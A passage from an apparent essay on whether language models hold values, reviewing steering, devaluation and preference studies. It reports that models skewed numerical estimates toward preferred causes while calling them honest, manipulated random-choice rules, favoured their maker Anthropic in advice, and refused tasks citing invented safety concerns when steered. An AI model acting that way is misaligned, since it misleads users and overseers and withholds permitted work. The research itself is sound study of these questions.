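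With the text encoder, the difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01. So the cruel character had some effect on the encoder, but not enough to reverse the order. A control prompt describing an AI with an inner life reduced the difference in Gemma without reversing it.

The cruel persona flipped the sign cleanly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the supplied answer. At the end of the request in both models, and at the end of the answer in Qwen, it narrowed the gap without reversing it. An instruction to lie also reversed the encoder's separation of true statements from false ones.

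Smaller changes to the prompt give more consistent evidence. When the researchers added a sentence such as "you adore cheese", the change in a cheese task's score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose that task, in both models. In another experiment, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the person liked a subject instead of disliking it. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen, the score of the task matching that subject rose more than those of the other 49 tasks.

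A description could still explain these results if it recorded "this task matches what the prompt says I like", and not only "this task is about cheese". Gilg and colleagues made that explanation less plausible by using prompts that express both a like and a dislike relevant to the same task. For example, one prompt expresses love of cheese and boredom with maths, and is followed by a maths problem about cheese. The problem matches both the stated like and the stated dislike, so a match alone doesn't determine whether to choose it. Changes in the score still correlated with changes in choice at 0.88.

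An evaluative representation of a task can pass the tracking test and still combine beliefs and values in one score, much like the verdict in the last row of the table. A model might give a maths problem a low score because it cares little about maths, or because it expects to get the answer wrong. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to change the model's expectation of success and its interest in maths separately, and observe its factual answers as well as its choices.

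### From a 17-point shift to almost complete control

For the control test, the researchers gave Gemma two tasks. They added the preference vector to its activity on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. At a strength of 6% of the activity's usual size, Gemma chose the task that received the addition about 99% of the time. When the researchers reversed the signs, it chose the same task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

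An earlier write-up of the project reported a shift of only about 17 percentage points. It used a probe direction from layer 31, close to where the utilities were easiest to read, and the effect peaked at a strength of 3%. The researchers later tried many layers and found that steering worked best from layers 17 to 26, with a peak at 23, whereas prediction was best at 32. They moved the intervention to layer 23 and reported results up to a strength of 6%. They also replaced the test pairs, which had been ones where the model's choices were split, with 150 pairs balanced between harmful and harmless tasks.

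Moving to an earlier layer probably explains much of the difference. By layer 31 the model may already have combined the information about the two tasks, so changing their scores there comes too late. The exact extremes are less certain than the general result, because the researchers chose the 6% limit after looking at the 150 pairs.

Steering had much less effect in Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs, it changed the rate of choosing a task by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering raised the maximum change in Qwen to only 17 points. Yet the Qwen probe predicted utilities better than the Gemma probe at the layers where the researchers steered. They suggest that Qwen may respond less to steering at a single layer because it processes each piece of text with only a few of its many specialised sub-networks. So far, the preference vector has passed the control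 test in only one model.

Even in Gemma, ordinary choices hardly depend on the preference vector alone. When Gilg and colleagues deleted it from the model's activity, 98 to 99% of choices stayed the same. Deleting a random direction changed more of them, with agreement as low as 75% at some layers. They take this as a sign that many directions contribute to the choices. They also removed the preference vector, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The later, perpendicular directions predicted utilities nearly as well on familiar topics, but only the original generalized to new ones.

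The deletion result raises a problem for the causal criterion, which concerns how much a state ordinarily contributes to a choice. Williams concludes that the researchers have found at most part of the mechanism, but also calls their steering the strongest evidence so far that a language model uses a shared scale of worth to choose.

### What else could the direction represent?

The preference vector may represent whatever the model is likely to write about next. Adding it to a task's words would then make the model more likely to continue with that task, even without evaluating it. The probe's training is partial evidence against this, because the model read each task on its own, with no alternative to choose. But each task was also a request, so the probe could still have learned how likely the model was to carry it out. A useful control would be to ask the model to choose one of two sentences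 to repeat, and test whether the same method finds a direction that predicts and steers those choices equally well.

Another result from Gemma suggests that much of the activity near the end of a prompt concerns the answer. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers copied the activity at the marker that closes the user's turn into a run with the same tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the choice about 84% of the time. When the second run contained two unrelated tasks, the copied activity still reversed the choice about 31% of the time, so some of it must have meant something like "pick the second one". The researchers copied the whole state, so the result doesn't show that the preference vector itself carries a position.

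A second rival reading is that the vector represents compliance with the persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues reply with several results:

- Steering made the cruel character choose harmless tasks, which goes against its prompt.
- Steering still worked when the persona prompt came in an earlier turn of the conversation.
- In a small Llama model, a probe trained on the default assistant also predicted the preferences of characters that fine-tuning had built into the weights, with no persona prompt.

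They also point out that strong steering in either direction made the default assistant refuse work, citing invented safety concerns at one extreme and dismissing tasks as beneath it at the other. Together these results make simple compliance an unlikely explanation, but they don't exclude a broader readiness to engage with whatever the steering marks out. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that explanations based on instruction following or on a task's prominence remain possible.

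The hardest alternative to rule out is general assent, meaning acceptance or endorsement of a task, opinion or factual claim. The probe scored 500 true and 500 false statements that the models could reliably tell apart. The average scores of the two groups differed by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. This difference could reflect a helpful assistant's preference for saying true things. When the prompt cast Gemma as a compulsive liar, the difference reversed to −1.84.

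That reversal counts against a plain belief about truth, since a liar has to track the truth to avoid it. But it doesn't favour preference over assent, because a model playing a liar might either prefer to say false things or represent false statements as the ones to endorse in that role.

### One axis for good and true

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found evidence for a direction of this mixed kind. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and identified the direction along which its activity varied most. At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation and correlated at 0.892 with the model's decision.

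The opinion direction also worked for matters of fact. Lu and colleagues derived a second direction from simple claims about which letter comes first in the alphabet, and the two directions' scores for those claims correlated at 0.995. They derived a third direction from the model's judgements of words as positive or negative, and its scores for those words correlated at 0.964 with scores on the opinion direction. They therefore call the opinion direction the Valence-Assent Axis, where valence is how good or bad something is.

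Steering along the axis changed choices between pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no clear effect on choices between "apple" and "banana", so the axis isn't a general signal for picking an option. Steering also changed factual verdicts and the reasoning that led to them. The steered model wrote that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h". Its answer to a question about toads and frogs emphasised their differences when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes". The researchers found the axis and its main effects in eight models.

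The axis is not a value by the standard from the taxi example, because it moves factual answers, which a changed value should leave alone. It is not a belief about any particular fact either, because it also moves opinions and preferences between words. Lu and colleagues suggest that it controls whether the model endorses or rejects a proposition. They expect it to have little influence on a sum like 3 + 8, where there is nothing to endorse. If they are right, steering for assent might change the answer to "Is the train likely to be late?" but not the answer to "How likely is the train to be late?". A researcher who asked only the second question could mistake assent for a value.

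The preference vector may have a similar effect on factual reports. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma long business documents, some with a hidden ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. In matching versions, a routine detail replaced the problem. Without steering, Gemma never reported a problem in the routine versions. With downward steering on the routine detail, it reported a problem 49% of the time, compared with 2% when the steering was applied to another part of the text.

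This could be an evaluation, if the model treats the passage as bad and then invents a reason, or it could be a general withdrawal of approval. The Valence-Assent Axis and the preference vector come from different models, so the resemblance between them is suggestive at most. A simple way to test how far the resemblance extends would be to steer Gemma along the preference vector while asking it about the order of the alphabet.

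### Pain and pleasure that lead to the same answer

In Bianco and Shiller's number game, pain was always the penalty for choosing 3 and pleasure was always the reward for choosing 2, so both favoured 2 over 3. Gemma-2-9B-it avoided 3 when 3 came with a numerical pain rating, and it chose 2 in about 98% of trials when 2 came with a numerical pleasure rating. The game, with its weak steering and null patching result, is therefore not a direct test of whether a model uses a representation of good and bad.

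The pain prompts and pleasure prompts led to the same choice, so a direction that separates them separates two descriptions that drive that choice. Even if the model weighed both pain and pleasure, replacing the average activity for one with the average for the other might not change its answer. To test whether the model evaluates them, Bianco and Shiller would need to move pain and pleasure between the options, so that "pain" sometimes counted against option 2 and "pleasure" sometimes counted in favour of option 3.

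The behavioural results also fit a description better than a steady concern for pleasure. When words such as "mild" or "intense" replaced the numbers, Gemma chose the pleasant option in only 1 of 400 trials. It avoided the painful option at every numerical rating from 1 to 10. Gemma might care enough about even slight pain to give up a point, or it might follow a rule about the word "pain". The strength of pain was easy to read from the model's activity, but the game gives no evidence that this information about intensity affected the decision.

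The direction's effect was also inconsistent across layers. Steering towards pleasure lowered the preference for 2 at layer 13 but raised it at layers 12 and 14. Gilg's team has better evidence of evaluation, because they kept the task constant and changed how favourably the model treated it.

### A habit with a score

The three tests largely rule out fixed descriptions of a task, at least in Gemma. They do much less to rule out habits, because a habit can have its own score. Williams notes that theories of learning use a single scale of value to explain how habitual actions develop. On these theories, an action that has often led to reward in some situation gets a high score, and the system later takes the highest-scoring action without predicting its consequences.

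Consider an invented model that received training under two prompts. Under one, reward followed whenever it chose maths tasks over fiction, and under the other, reward followed fiction. It has stored a score for each combination of prompt and subject:

| Prompt | Score for maths | Score for fiction |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 2 |

A probe trained on these scores would predict the model's choices under each prompt. Changing the prompt would reverse the difference between the subjects' scores from +2 to −2, and steering the scores would control the model's choices, so the model would pass all three tests. But if a user explained that nobody would read the maths answer, the scores under the first prompt would still be 2 and 0, unless training had also linked that explanation to less reward.

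Gemma's responses to new prompts make such a rigid habit unlikely, since training can hardly have given it a separate score for every task under every biography the researchers wrote. But a more general habit of favouring whatever the prompt describes favourably would explain the cheese lovers' choices and most of the cruel character's, since that character's prompt explicitly describes him as disgusted by constructive tasks. Weighing a love of cheese against boredom with maths is harder to explain as a habit, though a model could add up learned scores for the two phrases. In all these experiments, the researchers changed the prompt's description of the model's tastes, but never what completing a task would achieve.

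## Is the choice made for its outcome or out of habit?

A habit is a response that a cue triggers because of past training, regardless of what its outcome is now worth. A choice made for its outcome should change once the outcome stops being worth having. Psychologists have used this difference to classify rats' actions since the early 1980s, and in principle researchers could also use it to classify the states inside a network.

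### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported the classic outcome devaluation experiment in 1981. It had three stages:

1. **Training.** Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. **Devaluation.** Away from the lever task, the rats ate pellets and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. For comparison rats, eating and illness came at separate times. After several pairings, the first group ate fewer pellets.
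3. **Test.** The rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything.

The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed the lever less than the comparison rats. The lever no longer delivered pellets, so they could not have learned during the test that pressing led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately: pressing produces pellets, and pellets are bad.

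The companion test, contingency degradation, leaves the food's value unchanged but breaks its link with the action. Pellets arrive just as often whether or not the rat presses the lever, so a rat that presses to get pellets has no reason to continue. This test gives less clear evidence because the rat is at the lever while the link is being broken, and even a simple reflex might fade after enough trials.

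The amount of training also seems to matter. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a 1982 study by Adams in which devaluing the outcome no longer reduced well-practised pressing, though they also cite conflicting later work by Colwill and Triola.

### Three learners and a bad meal

*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) compares three explanations from reinforcement learning theory of how an agent might choose. In an invented maze, the left lever opens a red room containing food worth 10, and the right lever opens a blue room containing water worth 4. Three learners have practised until they all choose left.

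- **Stored scores (model-free control).** This learner keeps one number for each lever, 10 for left and 4 for right, with no record of what the lever leads to.
- **A model of the world (model-based control).** This learner knows that the left lever opens the red room, that the red room has food in it and that food is worth 10. It works through these steps each time it chooses.
- **Expected future states (the successor representation).** This learner stores how often it expects each lever to lead to each outcome, M, and separately stores what each outcome is worth, R.

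The successor learner computes the worth of a lever like this:

Worth = M(food) × R(food) + M(water) × R(water)

For the left lever, that gives 1 × 10 + 0 × 4 = 10. The full version also counts the rooms on the way and gives less weight to later states, but this makes no difference here.

Now the experimenter puts each learner directly into the red room, where the food makes the learner ill and the food's worth falls to 0. In a separate experiment, the food stays good but the two rooms swap contents, which the learners discover when they are put directly into the rooms. The learners don't touch a lever until the test. In both experiments, the right-hand lever has become the better choice.

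| Learner | Left and right after training | After food falls to 0 | After the rooms swap contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scores | 10 and 4: left | 10 and 4: left | 10 and 4: left |
| Model of the world | 10 and 4: left | 0 and 4: right | 4 and 10: right |
| Successor representation | 10 and 4: left | 0 and 4: right | 10 and 4: left |

The successor learner passes the devaluation test because it multiplies its old expectations by the new worth of food. It fails the swap test because it still expects the left lever to lead to food. A researcher who ran only one of these tests might call the learner goal-directed or habitual, depending on which test it was.

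After the swap, the successor learner still favours food over water but is wrong about where the food is. Because its mistake is a false belief, its entry for the worth of food is a much better candidate for a value than the stored score of 10, which doesn't distinguish food from the lever that used to produce it.

People seem to choose partly for the outcome and partly out of habit. Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Momennejad and colleagues in which people learned two sequences of images, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. The experimenters then swapped either the two amounts or the routes leading to them. People adjusted to both changes, but they adjusted better when the amounts were swapped, as one would expect if they relied partly on stored expectations about where each sequence led.

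### Carrying on is weak evidence of habit

Only the learner with stored scores keeps choosing left after the food goes bad, but an animal that carries on is not necessarily acting from habit. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues explain why in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*. Researchers diagnose a habit when they find no difference between responding for spoiled food and responding for good food, which can happen for many reasons. The animal may be confused, may never have learned which action earns which food, or may be trying things out because the food has stopped coming. The study may also be too small to detect a difference.

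Averages can mislead in the other direction. In one experiment that Watson and colleagues discuss, about two thirds of the people responded roughly as often for devalued food as for valued food. The group's average still showed a significant effect of devaluation, which would normally lead researchers to call the group goal-directed.

An animal may also need to experience an outcome to learn that its value has changed. Rats that had learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food while they were full did not press more when they were hungry. Hunger had made the food more valuable, but they had never eaten it while hungry.

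A lack of knowledge can look like habit in people too. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment by Gillan and colleagues on obsessive-compulsive disorder. The experimenters told participants that some outcomes were now worthless, and patients kept responding for those outcomes more often than healthy people did. But the patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome, and someone who doesn't know what an action produces has no reason to stop when the outcome becomes worthless.

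Habits have also been hard to produce in experiments. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods tend to stay sensitive to devaluation, yet people form habits every day when they have many alternatives. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to instill habits in healthy people through very long training, and failed each time.

A successful devaluation test is more informative than a failed one. If an action becomes less frequent only when its own outcome is devalued, something about that outcome must have influenced the choice.

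### What a habit stores

Psychologists disagree about what form a habit takes in the mind. *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (Zhang, van Wissen et al., 2021) traces the dispute to two laws proposed by Edward Thorndike. Under his law of effect, good results strengthen an action, which fits the view that a habit is a stored score for the action. Under his law of exercise, repetition alone strengthens the action, and the habit is only a link from a cue to a response.

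Zhang and colleagues take the second view and compute the strength of a habit, H, on a scale from 0 to 1:

New H = H − d × H + g × (1 − H) × B × C

B is 1 if the person performs the action and 0 otherwise, C is 1 if the cue is present, d is the rate of decay and g is the rate of gain. With H = 0.5, d = 0.02 and g = 0.1, performing the action when the cue is present raises the strength to 0.54, and skipping it lowers the strength to 0.49. The formula has no term for the action's outcome. Watson and colleagues discuss a similar proposal by Miller and colleagues, which they say has little direct experimental support. Miller and colleagues count stored scores as part of goal-directed control and use "habit" only for the effects of repetition.

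Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, built a language agent with habits of this value-free kind, taken from a collection of 571 everyday human habits. The agent picks the action with the highest drive:

Drive = w × Q + (1 − w) × H

Q is how well the action's predicted consequences serve the current goal. The weight w falls when the simulated character is stressed or tired. Suppose snacking in front of the television has a habit strength of 0.9, and the snack has just become worthless, so Q = 0. The alternative, going for a walk, has Q = 0.5 and a habit strength of 0. With w = 0.8, the drives are 0.18 for the snack and 0.40 for the walk, so the character goes for a walk and passes the devaluation test. With w = 0.6, the drives are 0.36 and 0.30, so the character snacks and fails. The habit is equally strong in both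 cases, so even a clear pass doesn't show that there is no habit.

A researcher who traced a habit to its internal state would find either a bare link or a stored score, depending on which side of the dispute is right. Counting a bare link as a value is clearly overgeneration. A stored score is harder to dismiss because, like the invented model's scores for maths and fiction, it could pass the tests for an evaluative representation. But it still favours pulling the left lever after the food has become worthless, when pulling no longer serves any purpose.

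### Devaluation for machines

In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber proposed a devaluation test for AI agents. They want to know when a machine can serve as a model of a human psychiatric process, and their example is compulsive behaviour. They have not run the experiment. It would go as follows:

1. Train an agent by reward to give particular responses to particular cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length.
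2. Devalue the outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it, or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless.
3. Test the agent without feedback, so that it learns nothing from the test.
4. Check whether it knows which outcome each response earns, and silence the internal pathway that links the cue to the response.

If the agent keeps making the choice out of habit, it should do so only after long training, it should know the outcomes, and it should stop when researchers silence the habit pathway. If it keeps making the choice because it has a poor grasp of outcomes, the amount of training should matter little and silencing the pathway should not make it stop. Watson and colleagues report that in rodents, disabling one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, turns habitual responding back into goal-directed responding. Running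 this test on a machine requires a network in which researchers can tell habitual control from goal-directed control, and the two may not be separate in a language model.

An agent built on a language model might behave habitually because the model's training text describes habits. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber would give an untrained copy of the agent a written account of the training history. If this "told copy" behaves like the trained agent, the experiment can't show that training did anything a description could not.

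Another problem is that a helpful chat model may take "blue tokens are now worthless" as a request to stop collecting them, and comply without ever having cared about them. A researcher could make this less likely by mentioning the devaluation only in passing, in a document the agent reads, and never naming the response that earns the tokens. To stop only that response, the agent would have to use its knowledge that the response earns blue tokens. Even then, it might stop in order to please the user, which is a different outcome from the one being tested.

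Setting the reward to zero without comment avoids giving the agent instructions, but it doesn't ensure that the agent stops wanting the outcome. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained in two stages kept their preferences for features of the first goal after the second stage, even when those features were no longer part of the objective. Such an agent might keep pursuing an unrewarded outcome because it still favours it, rather than out of habit. With rats, researchers offer the food freely to check that the animals now avoid it. A machine experiment needs a similar check, in which the agent can have the outcome without performing the trained action.

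Williams suggests a way to reward a language model without words. The model explores a maze, and after each move the experimenter steers its activity in a positive direction if it has reached gold and a negative one if it has reached mould. Later the experimenter reverses the signs. This experiment would show whether the model learns from the steering, but a learner with stored scores would also reverse its choices eventually, because the new signals still follow its own moves. The experimenter could turn this into a devaluation test by showing the model gold without any move, steering negatively, and then returning it to the maze with the steering off.

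### The nearest results on agents

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no devaluation experiments on language-model or reinforcement-learning agents. The closest study is *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which changed the agent's task rather than the value of an outcome. The researchers took moments from recorded sessions in a simulated household, a science laboratory and an online shop, and replaced the task with one for which the next recorded action was wrong. If the recorded agent had chosen a blue product, for example, the new task might be to choose a red one.

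They tested seven models of 3 to 32 billion parameters at several points during fine-tuning on such sessions. In most settings, the models repeated the unsuitable action more often as training went on. This resembles Adams's finding that well-practised rats keep pressing, but it could also reflect a general loss of sensitivity to instructions. The models' attention to the task description fell during training, so some may have repeated the action because they had not processed the new task.

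One case looks more like a habit. A model was trained to restate its task before acting. It correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as the recorded agent had done. The model had the right information, but that information did not determine its action. This is a single example, though, and a model may restate a sentence without using it to plan.

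Liu and colleagues also replaced the task description with "xxxx" and allowed the models to ask what was wanted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in the household, 36.7% in the laboratory and 94.6% in the shop. In the household, it acted 99.7% of the time when recent events suggested an obvious next step, and 28.9% of the time when something remained to be decided. Acting without a task is not always habitual, since some actions, such as opening a cupboard, are useful for many purposes, but buying something is harder to justify. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions in the shop without a task and acknowledged in 920 of them that it lacked the requirements. A second model, used as a judge, classified all 920 as depending on the missing details.

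An agent can also respond to a cue when doing so achieves nothing useful. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in grid mazes. The agent always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but a key that opened nothing also influenced its behaviour. The paper conjectures that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association might work as a habit, or as a false belief that the key will be useful.

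In each pair of model copies in Schulz and Scheuber's preprint *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), both copies received the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. Schulz and Scheuber report that the copy with control later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. So whether rewards depend on a network's actions affects how it later learns. The experiment did not test whether a trained response stops when rewards no longer depend on it.

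### The honest shop assistant

Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer, without thinking about it, that the cheaper kettle is just as good. She tells the truth out of habit, in the everyday sense, but it would be strange to conclude that she doesn't value honesty. If habits can express values, an action that persists after its outcome is devalued may still have a value behind it.

The result of the test depends on which outcome it devalues. Her honesty may have earned the shop loyal customers, whose loyalty is worth nothing if the shop is closing next week. If she still tells the truth, she resembles the rat that keeps pressing, but only because she wasn't being honest to win loyalty. A fair test would have to remove whatever makes truthfulness worthwhile. A card game in which everyone has agreed to bluffing comes close, because deceiving the other players wrongs nobody. If she can bluff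 there, her truthfulness depends on what makes it worthwhile, but if she can't help revealing her hand, it is more like a reflex.

A habit's history is a poor guide to whether it expresses a value now. Someone may become truthful because she cares about honesty, but a habit can also outlast the value behind it. A man who lost his faith years ago may still say grace before dinner. Another person may learn to tell the truth from fear of punishment and come to care about honesty later. History is an even poorer guide for a language model, whose habit of refusing certain requests may come from its developers' concern for safety, whether or not the model shares that concern.

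How readily a behavior can be corrected is a better guide. Zhang and colleagues describe the Dutch prime minister telling people at a COVID-19 press conference not to shake hands, then immediately shaking hands with a medical expert. He acted out of habit, against his own goal, but presumably would have stopped himself had he noticed. Someone who bites their nails may notice, want to stop and still carry on. A single slip doesn't show that a habit can't be corrected.

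However, a concern for public health would have corrected the handshake, and that concern is not part of the handshake habit. Likewise, the shop assistant's habit expresses honesty if a standing concern for honesty would stop or reshape it when necessary, and that concern is the value. Watson and colleagues describe one model of habit with a similar structure, in which goal-directed control starts a familiar sequence, such as driving to work, and the person then carries out the steps by habit without assessing each one.

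This division of labour is a problem for the causal criterion. During a routine sale, patching the assistant's concern for honesty might change nothing, while patching her habit would change what she says. The criterion would then count the habit as a value but not the concern for honesty behind it. To find that concern, a researcher would need situations in which it affects her choice, such as the card game.

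A model also has to change its behavior for the right reason. If it stops being truthful whenever a user asks, it is easy to correct, but its readiness to change is evidence of obedience. A model that valued honesty would bluff in a game the players had agreed to, but it would not lie to a customer for the convenience of the shop's owner.

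## Does a value have to work through many different means?

In a devaluation experiment, a rat's lever still works, but the pellets it delivers have been made unappealing. The opposite experiment would keep the pellets appealing, jam the lever and add a chain that also delivers them. A rat that wants pellets should start pulling the chain once it knows what the chain does, while a rat that only has a habit of pressing the lever has no reason to pull it.

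This suggests another condition, flexibility across means, under which a state is a value only if it leads the agent to take whatever available action serves the state's end, including actions the agent was never trained on. An action is available only if the agent knows what the action does. If the condition didn't cover untrained actions, an agent with separate trained responses for a lever, a chain and a button would meet it, even though the agent would fail if it had to press a pedal instead. Untrained actions are hard to identify for language models because nobody can list every action that their training text describes.

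A booking assistant that cares about the user's budget should also try a nearby airport, a discount code or an earlier date, even if its training only included choices between listed flights. The cached rule "pick direct flights" can't do any of this, because it gives one response to one feature of a listing.

Much of the evidence for values in language models comes from a single means, answering "A" or "B". Utilities fitted to these answers can be very orderly. Under the flexibility condition, that order reflects a value only if it also appears when the model could bring about the same outcomes in some other way.

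### Sixty pandas and an essay

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for the outcomes they choose. They had each of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, choose between outcomes in four areas. Three areas concerned lives saved, sorted by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth was political policy. The utilities they fitted predicted choices left out of the fitting with 94.4% accuracy on average.

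The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's entry won. For example, an essay about replacing street parking with bike lanes could win funding for a project that would save 60 giant pandas. Each task had two versions, one offering an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. A panel of three models compared the two entries in both orders, without seeing which outcome each was written for.

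If the ranked outcomes worked as incentives, entries written for the high-ranked ones should have won clearly more than half the comparisons. They won 51.2% (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The win rate also didn't reliably rise with the difference in utility. The slope was 0.0040, with a confidence interval from −0.0123 to 0.0203.

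Such a result means little if the models were already doing their best, or if the judges couldn't recognise better work. Zhou and Ackerman therefore changed other parts of the prompt:

| Changed prompt | Compared with | Judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|---|
| An appeal for the greatest possible effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
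| A harmful outcome if the entry wins | No outcome | 40.5% |
| A high-ranked outcome if the entry wins | A low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |

So the models could write better, and the judges noticed when they did. The appeal for effort also made the texts longer and their vocabulary more varied, while high-ranked outcomes produced no reliable change in any of these features. Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not change the main result. The models wrote no better when they could save 1,000 human lives than in a contest with nothing at stake.

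### Did the models take the contest seriously?

A reader commenting on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post summarising the study, objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The post's author replied that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same prompts and did change the writing. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had also checked the models' written reasoning and found signs of belief in the scenario much more often than signs of suspicion.

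The first reply shows that the models processed the outcome, but not that they believed in it. One of the harmful outcomes was research into bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Mentioning this might make an essay worse even in an obvious fiction, either because training discourages models from helping with such research or because disturbing text affects what they write next. The second reply is better evidence, though a model's written reasoning can leave out what influences its answer.

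Another reader asked how people behave in similar situations. The author agreed that human data would be useful, but said that collecting them was beyond the project's scope and budget and that the main point stood without them. The point does hold for these rankings in this contest, but supporting the broader claim, that the rankings are not desires of the kind that motivate people, requires human data. A professional translator might do equally good work whether her client supports pandas or elephants, and nobody would conclude that she has no preference between them.

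The contest also makes the link between effort and outcome uncertain. Suppose that trying harder raises an entry's chance of winning from 10% to 12%. The expected gain from trying harder is then 2 for an outcome worth 100 to the model, and 0.4 for an outcome worth 20. Either gain would be reason enough to try harder if extra effort had no downside for the model, but it is unclear what would count as a downside for a language model.

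### Estimates that land on the good side

A preference can also affect an outcome by changing an answer without improving it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend. If the estimate was above a threshold, they would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet. A second version of the prompt swapped the two causes.

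Let p be the share of estimates on the side that helps the good cause, averaged over both versions. The bias is then:

Bias = 2 × (p − 0.5)

A model that ignored the bet would have a bias of about 0, because half its estimates would fall on each side. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had biases of about 0.8, meaning around 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16. A preference for large numbers can't explain these biases, because it would help the good cause in one version and harm it in the other.

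In one case, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 answered below 40 million. The summary of its reasoning began with 450 spots per giraffe and about 120,000 giraffes, which makes 54 million spots. The model then lowered the spots per giraffe to 400, 350 and finally 300, and answered 36 million. It repeatedly described its estimate as honest while doing this.

Another experiment is closer to the flexibility condition. Models rated 100 leisure activities, and in separate conversations they had to pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends. Without tools, GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. With a tool that returned the exact time, the correlation fell to 0.53, and with a coin-flip tool it fell to 0.14. The clock left more room for manipulation because the model could see the time before deciding which activity it stood for.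 Claude Opus 4.7, which rated climbing Mount Baldy far above bottle service at a nightclub, used the rule that an even number meant the mountain when that rule favoured the mountain. When the same rule would have picked the nightclub, it used a different one.

Training is unlikely to have taught this trick directly, so it is good evidence that the model found a new way to satisfy a preference. It is less clear whether the model was serving its own ends or choosing what it thought was best for the friends. Betley and colleagues tested this by asking for ratings of the user's welfare. The model's own preferences usually predicted its picks better than these ratings did, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to settle the question. The giraffe estimates raise the same question, because a user who calls one cause good presumably wants it to get the money. When the estimate decided only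 whether the user or the friend would choose the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, though less than in the original bet.

Claude models also favoured Anthropic, the company that makes them. When a user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, the models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst. When a user asked for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one, Claude Fable 5 cited a paper about reshaping one's own job in 50% of answers if the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% if the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic. A concern for Anthropic's interests would explain these results, but so would a positive association that affects whatever the model writes near the company's name.

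### Advice, quizzes and self-reports

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, compared several possible effects of the same preferences. Five models ranked 72 entities and, in separate conversations, advised users on which ones to donate to. The advice closely matched the rankings, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice when the choice involved entities they ranked low.

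The effects on performance were much weaker. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and correct answers earned prize money that the user would donate to a named entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no reliable difference. In one of the models that did better, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. Slama and colleagues found no effect on agentic tasks that required tools, though they had too few trials to detect a small one.

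They suggest that training a model to be helpful may suppress its preferences when it works for a user. Alternatively, the preferences may be learned associations that produce stable rankings and little else. The advice results fit either suggestion. The questions "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are so similar that one association could produce the answers to both, so a close match between those answers is little evidence of flexibility.

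In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion. They had five older models rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of more than 1,300 tasks. In separate sessions, the models tended to choose tasks they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated with the quality of the finished work, with coefficients between 0.33 and 0.41.

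These correlations are hard to interpret because they compare work on different tasks. For example, counting from one to a billion gets a low rating, and no model can do it well. When a reader cited the study against Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion, the reply was that a model's liking for a task may itself be a prediction of how well it will do. If so, self-knowledge would explain a correlation between ratings and quality without any effect of motivation.

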